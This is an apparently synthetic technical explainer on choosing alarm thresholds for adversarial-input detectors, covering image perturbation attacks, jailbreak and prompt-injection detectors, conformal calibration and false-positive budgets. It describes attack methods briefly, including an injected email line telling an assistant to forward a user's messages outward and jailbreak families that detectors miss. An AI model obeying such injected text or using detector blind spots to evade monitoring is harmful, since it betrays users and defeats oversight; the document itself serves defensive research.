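# Setting the threshold of an adversarial-input detector from clean data or from known attacks

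## Scores, thresholds and the places where known attacks can enter

An adversarial input is one that someone has created or altered to make a machine-learning model misbehave. Operators of image classifiers and language models can put a detector in front of the model to catch such inputs. The detector gives each input a number, its anomaly score, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Operators can compute the threshold from the scores of ordinary inputs alone, or they can also collect known attacks and choose a threshold that works well on those. Attackers keep inventing new methods, however, so a threshold that works on known attacks may not work on future ones.

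### An altered photograph and a poisoned email

Take a photograph of a dog that an image classifier labels correctly. The attacker wants a second image that looks the same to a person but gets a different label. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a review of the field, write the condition as ‖x′ − x‖ < ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x). Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one, f the classifier and ε a cap on the size of the change. One of the oldest recipes, the fast gradient sign method, meets it in a single step:

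x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x, y))

The loss ℓ measures how wrong the classifier is about the true label y. Its gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that makes the classifier more wrong, and the attack moves every pixel by ε in that direction. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) gives ε = 8/255 as an example, which is 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. The classifier may then output "cat" for an image that a person still sees as a dog.

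*An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks* (Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob, 2022) describes two kinds of such perturbations. The change may be related to cats, in which case the altered image stays among the natural-looking ones, or it may be unrelated to cats and push the image in a direction that no natural image takes. A detector of unnatural inputs is more likely to catch the second kind.

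With language models, the attacker writes text. A prompt injection is text meant to override the instructions of the user or the application. The attacker can type it in directly or hide it in content that the system retrieves. For example, an employee might ask an assistant to summarise an email that contains a line telling the assistant to forward the employee's last ten messages to an outside address. A jailbreak is an attempt to get past the model's safety training, for instance by appending a machine-optimised string of characters to a request that the model would otherwise refuse. Both count as adversarial inputs. Ordinary inputs are called "clean", or "benign" in most of the language-model literature.

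An attack family is a group of attacks that share a method. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a paper on jailbreak detectors, uses twelve, including optimised suffixes, translation into Zulu, splitting a request into smaller parts, and persuasive paraphrase. The boundaries between families are partly a labelling choice. Three of the twelve are the same paraphrasing technique run with different generators, so a detector exposed to one has arguably been exposed to all three.

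### Score, threshold and the ROC curve

Write s(x) for the anomaly score of input x and t for the threshold. The detector raises an alarm when s(x) > t.

A detector can compute its score in many ways. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, cluster the internal activations that safe inputs produce in a language model, and score a new input by the distance from its activations to the nearest cluster centre. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, find the stored benign and malicious examples whose activations are closest to the new input's. Their score is the share of these examples that are malicious, averaged over a range of the model's layers.

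Some papers give higher scores to normal inputs. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) compute such a confidence score in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, and Lorenz and colleagues accept an input when its score is at or above the threshold. Flipping the sign turns such a score into an anomaly score and changes nothing else, so from here on a higher score always means a more suspicious input.

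Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold, and Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, define them as conditional probabilities:

- false-positive rate = P(s(x) > t, given that x is clean)
- detection rate = P(s(x) > t, given that x is an attack)

The detection rate is also called the true-positive rate or recall. Its denominator varies between papers. Aldahdooh and colleagues count only attacks that fool the classifier. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, counts every injection, regardless of what the language model would have done with it.

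Lowering t can raise the detection rate and the false-positive rate but never reduces either. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate across all values of t. As t falls from above every score, the curve steps right each time t passes the score of a clean input and up each time it passes the score of an attack. The height of the curve at each step right is therefore the share of attacks that score above that clean input. AUROC, the area under the curve, averages this share over all clean inputs, so it equals the probability that a random attack scores above a random clean input, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means every attack scores above every clean input, and 0.5 means the ordering is no better than chance.

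No threshold appears in that definition, and this is why AUROC can mislead an operator. Suppose clean scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Attack A produces scores with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, attack B scores with mean 4.47 and standard deviation 3. The AUROC is 0.92 for both. A formula that Ye and colleagues derive for normally distributed scores gives the detection rates:

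| False-positive rate | Threshold | Detection rate, attack A | Detection rate, attack B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1.64 | 64% | 83% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 37% | 76% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 14% | 68% |

An operator with a false-positive budget (the highest false-positive rate they can tolerate) of 1% catches twice as many of attack B as of attack A, and the AUROC does not show this difference. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) makes the same distinction between a ranking view of a detector, based on whether attacks score above benign prompts, and a deployment view, in which the detector has to allow or block each prompt within a limit on false positives.

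A detector can miss an attack for two reasons. With the clean scores above and a budget of 1%, it cannot catch an attack that scores 0.5, because a threshold low enough to do so would also flag about 31% of clean inputs. This is a ranking failure, and only a better score can fix it. If the detector misses an attack that scores 3 because the threshold was set at 4, that is a threshold failure. Lowering t to 2.33 would have caught the attack within the budget.

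### Why a 5% false-positive rate is expensive

When attacks are rare, a detector with a 5% false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack and the detector catches 90% of attacks. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks and 99,900 are clean. The detector flags 90 of the attacks and 4,995 of the clean inputs. Only 1.8% of its 5,085 alarms are real attacks, which is about 55 false alarms for every real one.

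In general, if π is the share of attacks in the traffic, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real (the precision) is

πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Improving D barely helps here. Even if the detector caught all 100 attacks, only 2.0% of its alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real at D = 90%, F would have to fall to about 0.09%, and attacks A and B give very different results that far down the curve.

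Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for computer networks and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. The argument applies directly to adversarial-input detectors. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) notes that a system which screens every output of an AI agent's tools receives far more benign outputs than injected ones, and therefore treats low false-positive rates as the ones that matter. The problem is easy to overlook in a results table because the false-positive rate and the miss rate do not depend on how common attacks are, although the risk in deployment does, as *Confidently Wrong* (2026) stresses.

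The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. If it sends the input to a human reviewer, it wastes the reviewer's time. If it blocks the input, a legitimate request never reaches the model. Shire and Kim consider this worse than an ordinary refusal by a language model, which a user can sometimes get around by rephrasing.

The rate also depends on which clean inputs are used to measure it. A security trainer's question about how prompt injection works is benign, but it is more likely to trigger the detector than a question about cooking because it shares vocabulary with an attack. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) says that a precision figure means little unless the negatives used to calculate it are stated.

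### Three places where labelled attacks can enter

A labelled attack is an example that the detector's builder knows is an attack. The builder can use such examples to set the threshold, choose the score's settings, or train the score, and the consequences differ for each use.

If known attacks influence only the threshold, the scores and the ranking of inputs don't change. The ROC curve and the AUROC therefore stay the same, and the detector only moves to another point on that curve. Attack labels used this way can fix a threshold failure but not a ranking failure. Azov and colleagues isolate this step in what they call a threshold-only regime, where they recalibrate one threshold for each model and input type (text or image) and keep the rest of the configuration fixed. Whether the attacks in the calibration data affect that threshold depends on the rule for choosing it. If an operator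 uses a quantile of the clean scores, for example, the attacks have no effect.

The settings of a score are the few choices left open once its general form is fixed. Most of the detector of Lee and colleagues, for example, can be built without attacks. For each class of image and each layer of the network, it fits a normal distribution to the features of the training images. It then measures how far a new image lies from the closest class, scaling each direction by how much the training features vary in it (the Mahalanobis distance). The final score is a weighted sum of these distances, one per layer, computed after adding a small amount of noise to the image. The weights come from a logistic regression, a simple classifier. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) describes this classifier as trained on both benign and adversarial data. If the known attacks show up mostly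 in the early layers, those layers get most of the weight. The size of the noise and the choice of layers are settings of the same sort.

Changing a setting reorders the inputs, so it can improve or damage the ranking. Some adjustments that look like thresholding also reorder the inputs. Chen and colleagues describe a correction that rescales and shifts the score separately within each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the data from unfamiliar benign sources. Shifting one cluster's scores has the same effect as giving that cluster its own threshold. A detector with a separate threshold for each cluster therefore has a different score, and it belongs with the settings rather than with the single threshold t.

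Labelled attacks influence a detector most when they are used to train the score itself. SALLIE's score depends on a reference collection of roughly 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious examples, and it could not be computed without the malicious ones. The same is true of an ordinary classifier that learns to separate injections from benign prompts. Such a score has many adjustable parts, and it can learn features specific to the attacks in its training set as easily as features that attacks share.

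A single detector can use labels at several of these points or at only one. Ye and colleagues, for instance, divide detection into two stages. The first may use labelled anomalies to train the score, but the second sets the threshold from the scores of normal data alone.

### One vocabulary, several meanings

The words "supervised", "semi-supervised" and "unsupervised" are very poor guides to these differences, because papers define them differently. Aldahdooh and colleagues call a detector supervised if its design or training used adversarial examples and unsupervised if it used normal data only. Ye and colleagues call a model semi-supervised if it was trained on normal data only and supervised if the training set also included some labelled anomalies. They note in footnotes that other authors call the first kind unsupervised and the second semi-supervised. *From Unsupervised to Semi-supervised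 Anomaly Detection Methods for HRRP Targets* (2021), a paper on radar signals, uses the terms this way. *ADBench* (2022), a large benchmark of anomaly detectors, mentions both senses of "semi-supervised" within one paragraph.

Ramachandra, Jones and Vatsavai (2020) observe in *A Survey of Single-Scene Video Anomaly Detection* that some authors speak of weak supervision because setting the threshold requires an auxiliary dataset, while others ignore that dataset when they name their method. They conclude that the terms for supervision confuse readers, and ask researchers to describe the whole set-up instead.

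Two of the detectors above are called unsupervised even though known attacks shaped their scores. Goibert and colleagues use the term for an experiment on a dataset with 100 image classes because the final classifier trains only on clean data, yet they adapt the method's parameters to each attack. Chen and colleagues still list their detector among the "unsupervised" methods after the correction that uses 1% of the unsafe data. Both uses are defensible under some definition of the term, but readers can't tell from the label that known attacks were involved.

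Descriptions of a detector are clearer when they name the stage where attacks were used. A clean-only threshold is computed from the scores of clean inputs alone. An attack-tuned threshold is chosen to do well on both clean inputs and labelled attacks. Both terms describe only the threshold, so how the score was produced has to be stated separately. An unseen attack comes from a family that was not used to train the score, choose its settings or set the threshold. Under this deliberately strict definition, an attack does not count as unseen if a builder picks layer 20 because it does well against that attack, even if the builder never trains on it.

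### The question

When does using known attacks help against attacks that nobody has yet seen?

New attacks often borrow from old ones, and they all have to make the same model misbehave, so labelled examples may reveal where in the model attacks leave a trace. But Chen and colleagues argue that the mix of unsafe inputs can change drastically during deployment, and that a detector fitted to a fixed set of them may generalise poorly. An attacker who knows how the detector works can also target whatever the known examples don't cover.

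Suppose nearly all clean inputs score below 2 and every known attack scores above 6. Any threshold between 2 and 6 separates the two groups equally well, and the labelled attacks give no reason to prefer one over another. A detector with a threshold of 2.1 would catch a new attack that scores 3, but one with a threshold of 4 would miss it.

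## Thresholds set from clean inputs alone

The false-positive rate depends only on the scores of clean inputs, so an operator can control it without any attack examples. In the example with clean scores below 2 and known attacks above 6, this approach puts the threshold near 2 without using the attack scores. The method takes a few lines of code. It keeps the average false-positive rate within the budget whatever scoring function the detector uses, but it does not guarantee any detection rate.

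### The quantile rule

The operator scores n clean inputs that were not used to build the score (the calibration set) and sorts the results from highest to lowest. The threshold is the k-th highest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down to a whole number and α is the maximum allowed false-positive rate.

With n = 200 clean inputs and a false-positive budget of α = 5%, α(n + 1) is 10.05, so the threshold is the tenth-highest clean score. The "+ 1" counts the new input being tested. When n is large, the 95th percentile of the clean scores gives almost the same threshold.

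The same rule has a second form, which comes from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that work with any score. The conformal p-value of a new input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x)) / (n + 1)

A small p-value means that few clean inputs look as suspicious as x, and the detector raises an alarm when p(x) ≤ α. This rule flags the same inputs as the threshold, because p(x) ≤ α means that at most k − 1 calibration scores are as high as s(x), so s(x) exceeds the k-th highest. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses these p-values to detect outliers in general. One can also compute them against a sample of known attacks to test whether an input resembles those attacks.

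### Why false alarms stay within the budget

The guarantee is that a new clean input raises an alarm with probability at most α. It requires only exchangeability, which means that the new clean input and the n calibration inputs are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from the same traffic are exchangeable.

Each of the n + 1 pooled scores has a rank, which is the number of scores in the pool that are at least as high, counting itself. The new input's p-value is its rank divided by n + 1, so the input raises an alarm exactly when its rank is k or less.

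At most k members of the pool can have a rank of k or less. All of these members score at least as high as the lowest-scoring one among them, so they all count towards its rank, which is at most k.

By exchangeability, the new input is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 members, so the probability that its rank is k or less is at most k/(n + 1), which is at most α. If there are no ties, this probability is exactly k/(n + 1).

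The proof does not depend on how the score works. A detector that gave every input a random number would still meet a 5% false-positive budget, but it would catch only about 5% of attacks. The proof does require the score to treat the calibration inputs and the new input alike. If a builder trains a score on some clean images and then calibrates on the same images, their scores will tend to be lower than those of new clean images. The threshold will then be too low, and the detector will flag more clean inputs than the budget allows.

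### How far one calibration set can miss

The bound of α holds on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, but the operator draws only one and may keep the resulting threshold for months.

For independent inputs with continuous scores, the spread has an exact formula. For each calibration input, let U be the share of all clean traffic that scores higher. U is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the threshold is the k-th highest calibration score, the detector's false-positive rate is the U of that input, which is the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers. That quantity follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, a result that *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) takes from earlier work. Its mean is k/(n + 1) and its standard deviation is

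√( k(n + 1 − k) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)) )

| Clean inputs (n) | k | Mean false-positive rate | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 1.5 points |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5.0% | 0.2 points |
| 999 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1 points |
| 99,999 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.01 points |

When the threshold is the tenth-highest score among 200 clean inputs, the true false-positive rate exceeds the 5% limit for 45% of calibration sets and exceeds 7% for about one in ten. An operator who can't accept that risk can use the sixth-highest score instead. This higher threshold reduces the chance of exceeding 5% to about 6% and the average false-positive rate to 3.0%, but the detector misses more attacks. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* develops more general corrections of this kind.

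As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* points out, p-values that share a calibration set depend on one another. More traffic therefore does not average out an error in the threshold, because a threshold that was set too low is too low for every input.

Small budgets require many more clean inputs. The smallest possible p(x) is 1/(n + 1), so a budget of 0.1% requires at least 999 clean inputs. With 998, k rounds down to 0 and the detector never raises an alarm. With 999, the threshold is the highest clean score, and there is a 14% chance that the true false-positive rate is more than twice the budget. For small budgets, the standard deviation is roughly the mean divided by √k, so getting within about 10% of a 0.1% target takes around 100,000 clean inputs. Budgets this small are realistic, since the earlier base-rate example needed a false-positive rate of about 0.09% for half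 the alarms to be real.

### Two image detectors from 2017

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) scores an image by how much the classifier's output changes when the image is simplified, or "squeezed". Squeezing can mean, for example, allowing fewer brightness levels or replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities for the original and squeezed images, and ranges from 0 to 2. When several squeezers are combined, the detector uses the largest score.

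They considered choosing the threshold that maximises accuracy on clean and adversarial images together, and decided against it because real traffic is mostly benign. Instead, they chose a threshold that at most 5% of the legitimate images in one half of their data exceeded. The other half gave these results:

| Images | False-positive rate | Detection rate, successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
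| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 3.98% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour images) | 4.93% | 84.5% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 8.33% | 85.9% |

The ImageNet false-positive rate of 8.33% could be due to small samples rather than a failure of the rule. The threshold was set on about 450 legitimate images and tested on about as many. The combined sampling noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so this rate is more than two standard deviations above the target, which is unlucky but possible for the worst of three datasets.

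The detection rates are averages over very different attacks. On CIFAR-10, one threshold detects every example from two variants of a slow, optimisation-based attack but only 21% of those from the fast gradient sign method, an older and much simpler attack. No one could have predicted this weakness from the clean scores. Xu and colleagues suspect that the older attack makes larger changes, which squeezing does not undo.

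Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained only on normal images should rebuild them well and unusual images badly, so the rebuilding error can serve as an anomaly score. They set the threshold for this score on a validation set of normal images, subject to a limit on the false-positive rate. (The paper says to pick the highest threshold that meets the limit, but it must mean the lowest, since raising the threshold never adds false positives.) A second score compares the classifier's output on the original image with its output on the rebuilt one.

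MagNet flags an image if any of its detectors does. Two detectors that each have a 1% false-positive rate can therefore have a combined rate of up to 2%, so the operator has to divide the total allowed false-positive rate between them. Feature squeezing avoids this problem because it applies a single threshold to the maximum of its scores.

Xu and colleagues also compared feature squeezing with MagNet at equal false-positive rates by adjusting feature squeezing's thresholds to match MagNet's rates. At 0.40% on MNIST, MagNet detected 96% of successful attacks and feature squeezing detected 79%. At 1.28% on CIFAR-10, feature squeezing detected 62% and MagNet 50%. Neither score is better in general, and feature squeezing's detection rate fell by about 20 percentage points on each dataset at these lower false-positive rates.

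An attacker who knows the threshold can search for adversarial inputs that score below it. Xu and colleagues ran an attack that looks for images that fool the classifier and score below their MNIST threshold. It succeeded on 68% of images when it could change pixels without limit, although many of the resulting images were unrecognisable. It succeeded on 1% when it could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Meng and Chen report that MagNet's performance dropped sharply once the attacker knew its parameters.

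### Jailbreak detectors trained on safe inputs

In 2025 several groups applied the same idea to vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images. *JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to turn content policies into a list of unsafe concepts, such as phishing or data breaches. The detector measures how closely an input matches each concept, and an autoencoder trained on safe inputs reconstructs this pattern of matches. A large reconstruction error suggests a jailbreak. The detector needs no harmful examples, although the concept list does contain information about harm.

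Much simpler scores can do as well on the same test. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) recorded the activations that 414 safe inputs produced in the middle of the model LLaVA, and scored each new input by how far its activations were from these. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.994 and a nearest-neighbour distance 0.964, against 0.955 for JailDAM. But the safe inputs all came from one dataset and the attacks from others, so these scores may partly reflect the difference between datasets.

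Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) also explain how they set the threshold in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*. A simple classifier at each layer of the model estimates how unsafe the input looks at that layer. An autoencoder trained on 320 safe inputs reconstructs the list of estimates, and its error is the anomaly score. The threshold is the 90th percentile of the scores of about 200 safe items. A revised version, *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), uses about 100 safe items from a different dataset. With n = 100 and k = 10, the false-positive rate has a mean of 9.9% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. In the earlier example of 100,000 inputs, a rate of 10% means nearly 10,000 false alarms.

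The revised version also reports detection at a false-positive rate of 1%. For LLaVA, the six attacks compare as follows:

| Attack | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HADES | 0.999 | 98% |
| VAJM | 0.996 | 80% |
| FC-Attack | 0.990 | 48% |
| UMK | 0.976 | 22% |
| JOOD | 0.967 | 44% |
| MML | 0.965 | 0% |

These detection rates are rough, because 1% of the 400 clean test inputs is only four inputs. But the zero for MML is not a fluke, since it recurs on both other models that Liang and colleagues tested. MML hides a harmful request in mirrored text and a scrambled word list, which the model has to piece together. On LLaVA, all MML attacks score between 0.44 and 0.54. Clean inputs average about 0.1, but some score as high as 0.75. The 90th-percentile threshold of 0.253 therefore catches every MML attack, while a threshold strict enough for a 1% budget catches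 none, which is worse than assigning scores at random. This is a ranking failure, because more than 1% of clean inputs score above every MML attack.

### When clean traffic changes

Exchangeability fails when clean inputs in deployment follow a different distribution from those in the calibration set. Suppose clean scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and new users raise the mean by 0.5. A threshold calibrated to flag 5% of clean inputs now flags 12.6%, about 2.5 times the intended rate. The proportional increase is larger in this example for a stricter threshold calibrated to 0.1%, which now flags 0.48%, nearly five times the intended rate.

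The two versions of the detector by Liang and colleagues show how large such differences between benchmarks can be. For the earlier version, they report average LLaVA scores on three collections of harmless questions about images: 0.024 on MOAT, the dataset used to set the threshold, 0.010 on SEED-Bench and 0.107 on MM-Vet2. The average MM-Vet2 score is above the MOAT threshold of 0.075. On SEED-Bench, by contrast, the threshold gives fewer false alarms than intended. The reported F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) is 0.988 with every attack caught, which implies about 10 false alarms in 400 clean inputs, or 2.5% instead of the intended 10%. When Liang and colleagues later set the threshold on MM-Vet2, they got 0.253, more than three times the MOAT threshold.

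That later threshold suits its test well because the clean test inputs also come from MM-Vet2. To check unfamiliar material, Liang and colleagues scored harmless questions about art, computer science and mathematics, and found averages similar to or below those for MM-Vet2. This is encouraging, but they report only averages and standard deviations, not the share of questions above the threshold. Prompts from real users may also differ from all of these collections.

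Recalibrating on fresh clean inputs restores the false-positive rate, but the detector may then miss many attacks. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* added unfamiliar safe data, including questions about medical images, to a test of JailDAM. Precision fell from 0.95 to 0.57, or from about one false alarm for every 19 detected attacks to about three for every four. Some of this drop could come from the larger share of clean inputs in the test. But the AUROC, which does not depend on that share, also fell from 0.91 to 0.71, so many of the new safe inputs score higher than attacks. Raising the threshold enough to remove those false alarms would let many attacks through.

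JailDAM updates its list of unsafe concepts while it runs, which changes how it scores inputs. Calibration scores from the first day are therefore not comparable with scores from the hundredth, even if the traffic stays the same. An operator who wants the guarantee would have to freeze the list or rescore the calibration set after each update. Rescoring works only if the updates treat new inputs and calibration inputs the same way.

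### Choices made after looking at attack results

Even when a detector's threshold is set from clean inputs alone, attack results can shape the rest of its design. In feature squeezing, for example, Xu and colleagues tried several combinations of squeezers and kept the one with the best detection results across all their attacks. So none of the attacks in their evaluation was unseen in the strict sense.

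On CIFAR-10, with the same 5% rule for each threshold, the eleven individual squeezers that Xu and colleagues tried caught between 1.3% and 83.6% of successful attacks. Clean images alone would not have identified the best one. They prefer squeezers with low thresholds because these barely disturb legitimate images, but the squeezer with the lowest threshold (0.28) caught 48% of attacks, while the one that caught 83.6% had a threshold of 1.13. Squeezers that work on these attacks may fail on a different kind, as they already do on the fast gradient sign method. This is a bigger risk than overfitting to individual attack images, since there are so few candidates.

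MagNet is a milder case. Meng and Chen trained no detector on adversarial images, but they added the second score because the first was weak against attacks with small reconstruction errors, and they found the second more sensitive to powerful attacks. Their reason for adding it is general and would also apply to attacks they had not tried.

The safe-only experiment on LLaVA's activations is less clearly free of malicious data. It uses layer 16, which *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* describes only as a middle layer. Elsewhere, the paper ranks layers by how well they separate benign prompts from malicious ones, and layer 16 is among its top three for LLaVA. If that ranking guided the choice, labelled malicious prompts influenced a detector supposedly built without any. The effect is probably small for the Mahalanobis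 score, because the same method still reached an AUROC of 0.977 on embeddings from FLAVA, a separate model, which involved no choice among LLaVA's layers. The nearest-neighbour score fell further, from 0.964 with LLaVA to 0.887 with FLAVA.

Liang and colleagues state that their detector uses harmful examples. Its autoencoder trains only on safe inputs, but the layer classifiers beneath it train on 100 pairs of safe and harmful prompts. The harmful prompts are plain requests with no jailbreak applied, so whether the jailbreaks in the test still count as unseen depends on whether a plain harmful request counts as an attack. The choice of prompts seems to matter little, since replacing them with another collection changed the average AUROC by at most 0.015.

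Attack results could also have influenced two other settings, the accuracy a layer's classifier needs for the layer to be kept and the percentile used for the threshold. Liang and colleagues compared values of both on attack results, but they would have chosen different values if they had been tuning these settings to the attacks. Their accuracy cut-off of 0.90 was not the best on any of the three models, and raising it to 0.95 would have lifted the average AUROC on CogVLM from 0.971 to 0.984. In the earlier version, the F1 score kept rising as the percentile went up, so a percentile above the 90th would have scored higher.

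## Thresholds tuned on known attacks, and when labels can help

In the detectors above, known attacks influenced the settings of the score. They can also be used to set the threshold without changing the score, by picking the threshold that works best on a labelled set of clean inputs and attacks. If the operator has already fixed a false-positive budget and the detector has a single score, no collection of attacks can improve on a threshold set from clean data alone. If the budget is still open, labels can help the operator decide how many false alarms to accept, but the resulting threshold may suit only the attacks in the collection.

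### Tuning objectives

The builder scores the labelled set, tries every candidate threshold and keeps the one with the best value of some objective. Write F for the false-positive rate and D for the detection rate at threshold t. Four objectives are common:

- Balanced accuracy is the average of D and 1 − F. Maximising it also maximises Youden's J, which is D − F and is popular in medical testing.
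- The g-mean is √(D(1 − F)). It is close to zero whenever either factor is.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN count the detected attacks, the false alarms and the missed attacks.
- Expected cost is C_FP(1 − π)F + C_FN π(1 − D), which the builder minimises. Here π is the share of attacks, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss.

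Lowering t slightly catches a few more attacks, in proportion to the height of the attack's score distribution at t. It also flags a few more clean inputs, in proportion to the height of the clean distribution there. At the best threshold the two effects balance, so each objective amounts to a required value for the ratio of these heights, the likelihood ratio:

| Objective | Likelihood ratio (attack/clean) at the best threshold |
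| --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 |
| g-mean | D / (1 − F) |
| F1 | odds × TP/(TP + FP + FN) |
| Expected cost | odds × cost ratio |

The odds are the number of clean inputs per attack, (1 − π)/π, and the cost ratio is C_FP/C_FN. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) derive the condition for F1 in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. The condition for expected cost is standard, and accuracy is the special case where both errors cost the same.

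Now suppose that clean scores follow N(0,1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the attack shifts the mean to m without changing the spread. The likelihood ratio at t is then exp(mt − m²/2). Setting it equal to odds × cost ratio and taking logarithms gives

t = m/2 + ln(odds × cost ratio)/m

*Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) gives the same formula for human observers, but measures t from the midpoint between the two means. Balanced accuracy makes the logarithm zero, so its threshold is m/2, where the two curves cross. The g-mean has the same optimum here because the curves are mirror images.

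The attack strength, m, appears in both terms. If one input in 1,000 is an attack and a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, then odds × cost ratio is 9.99.

| Attack's mean score | Threshold, balanced accuracy | False-positive rate | Threshold, expected cost | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 31% | 2.80 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 16% | 2.15 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.3% | 2.58 | 0.5% |

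A weaker attack always leads to a lower threshold and more false alarms when the threshold is tuned for balanced accuracy. But with these costs, the weakest attack leads to the highest threshold, because lowering it would add too few detections to offset the extra false alarms. An operator therefore has to know both the objective and the attack to interpret a tuned threshold.

### Costs hidden in the objective and the data

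Balanced accuracy implicitly weights misses against false alarms according to the prevalence of the condition, as Smits (2010) shows in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*. If a quarter of patients have a disease, it treats one missed patient as equal to three healthy people misdiagnosed. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, it treats one miss as equal to 999 false alarms. Smits accepts this weighting for screening a population where disease is rare and a positive result means only a visit to the doctor. The equivalent here would be an alarm that triggers a quick second check, but the weighting is a poor match for an alarm that blocks a user's request.

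For F1 and plain accuracy, the best threshold also depends on the mix of attacks and clean inputs in the tuning set. With a known attack at N(4,1) and equal numbers of attacks and clean inputs, the best F1 threshold is 1.99, which flags 2.3% of clean inputs. If only the mix changes, to one attack per 1,000 inputs, the best threshold is 3.58, which flags 0.02%. F1 can also favour very low thresholds when the score is weak. For an attack at N(1,1) and an equal mix, the best F1 threshold flags 53% of clean inputs, and Lipton and colleagues prove that when the score has no information, the best policy for F1 is to flag everything.

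Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion*, study what happens when the true class proportions are unknown. In their illustration, scores follow N(0,1) in the first class and N(2,1) in the second. The threshold that minimises overall error is 1 when the classes are equally common, with 15.9% false positives. If the second class is twice as common as the first, the threshold drops to 0.65 and the false-positive rate rises to 25.7%. A threshold set to allow 5% false positives stays at 1.65 in both cases, because neither F nor D depends on how common the classes are.

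Xia and colleagues also tested this on posts from Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging platform where censors delete many posts about strikes. They most wanted to avoid discarding the strike posts that remained, so those posts correspond to clean inputs here. Only 774 of 4,579 labelled posts were about strikes, and classifiers that minimised overall error misclassified 67% to 100% of the strike posts. When the thresholds were set to cap that error at 20%, the same kinds of classifier misclassified 15% to 20%. Someone building an attack-tuned detector has a similar problem, because the number of attacks in the tuning set usually depends on how many were easy to collect.

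### With a fixed budget, labels add nothing

For a fixed score and false-positive budget α, the thresholds that meet the budget are a lowest value t_α and every value above it, because raising the threshold never adds false positives.

If a permitted threshold t is above t_α, any input that scores above t also scores above t_α. The detector therefore catches every attack with t_α that it catches with t, so t cannot have a higher detection rate. This argument applies to each input separately, so it holds for known attacks, unseen attacks and any mixture of them, without assumptions about how their scores are distributed.

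The lowest permitted threshold is thus best for every attack and depends only on clean scores, so labelled attacks can't improve the choice. The operator can still use them to measure how many known attacks the detector catches, and may decide to replace the detector if it catches too few.

The operator still has to estimate t_α from a sample, and only more clean inputs make that estimate more accurate. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, give a procedure that can train the score on labelled examples of both classes but sets the threshold using only held-out examples of the class to be protected (here, clean inputs). It chooses the lowest threshold for which the chance of exceeding the budget is at most δ (5% by default). With the earlier 200 clean inputs and 5% budget, this is the fifth-highest clean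 score, which has a 2.6% chance of exceeding the budget. In a simulation by Tong and colleagues, thresholds chosen by cross-validation exceeded the budget about half the time.

Azov and colleagues choose thresholds for their detector SALLIE by minimising the miss rate on validation data, subject to a false-positive rate below 0.1%. For a single fixed score, t_α is always a solution to this problem, no matter which attacks the data contain. The labels do matter for SALLIE, because Azov and colleagues also use this criterion to choose the detector's configuration.

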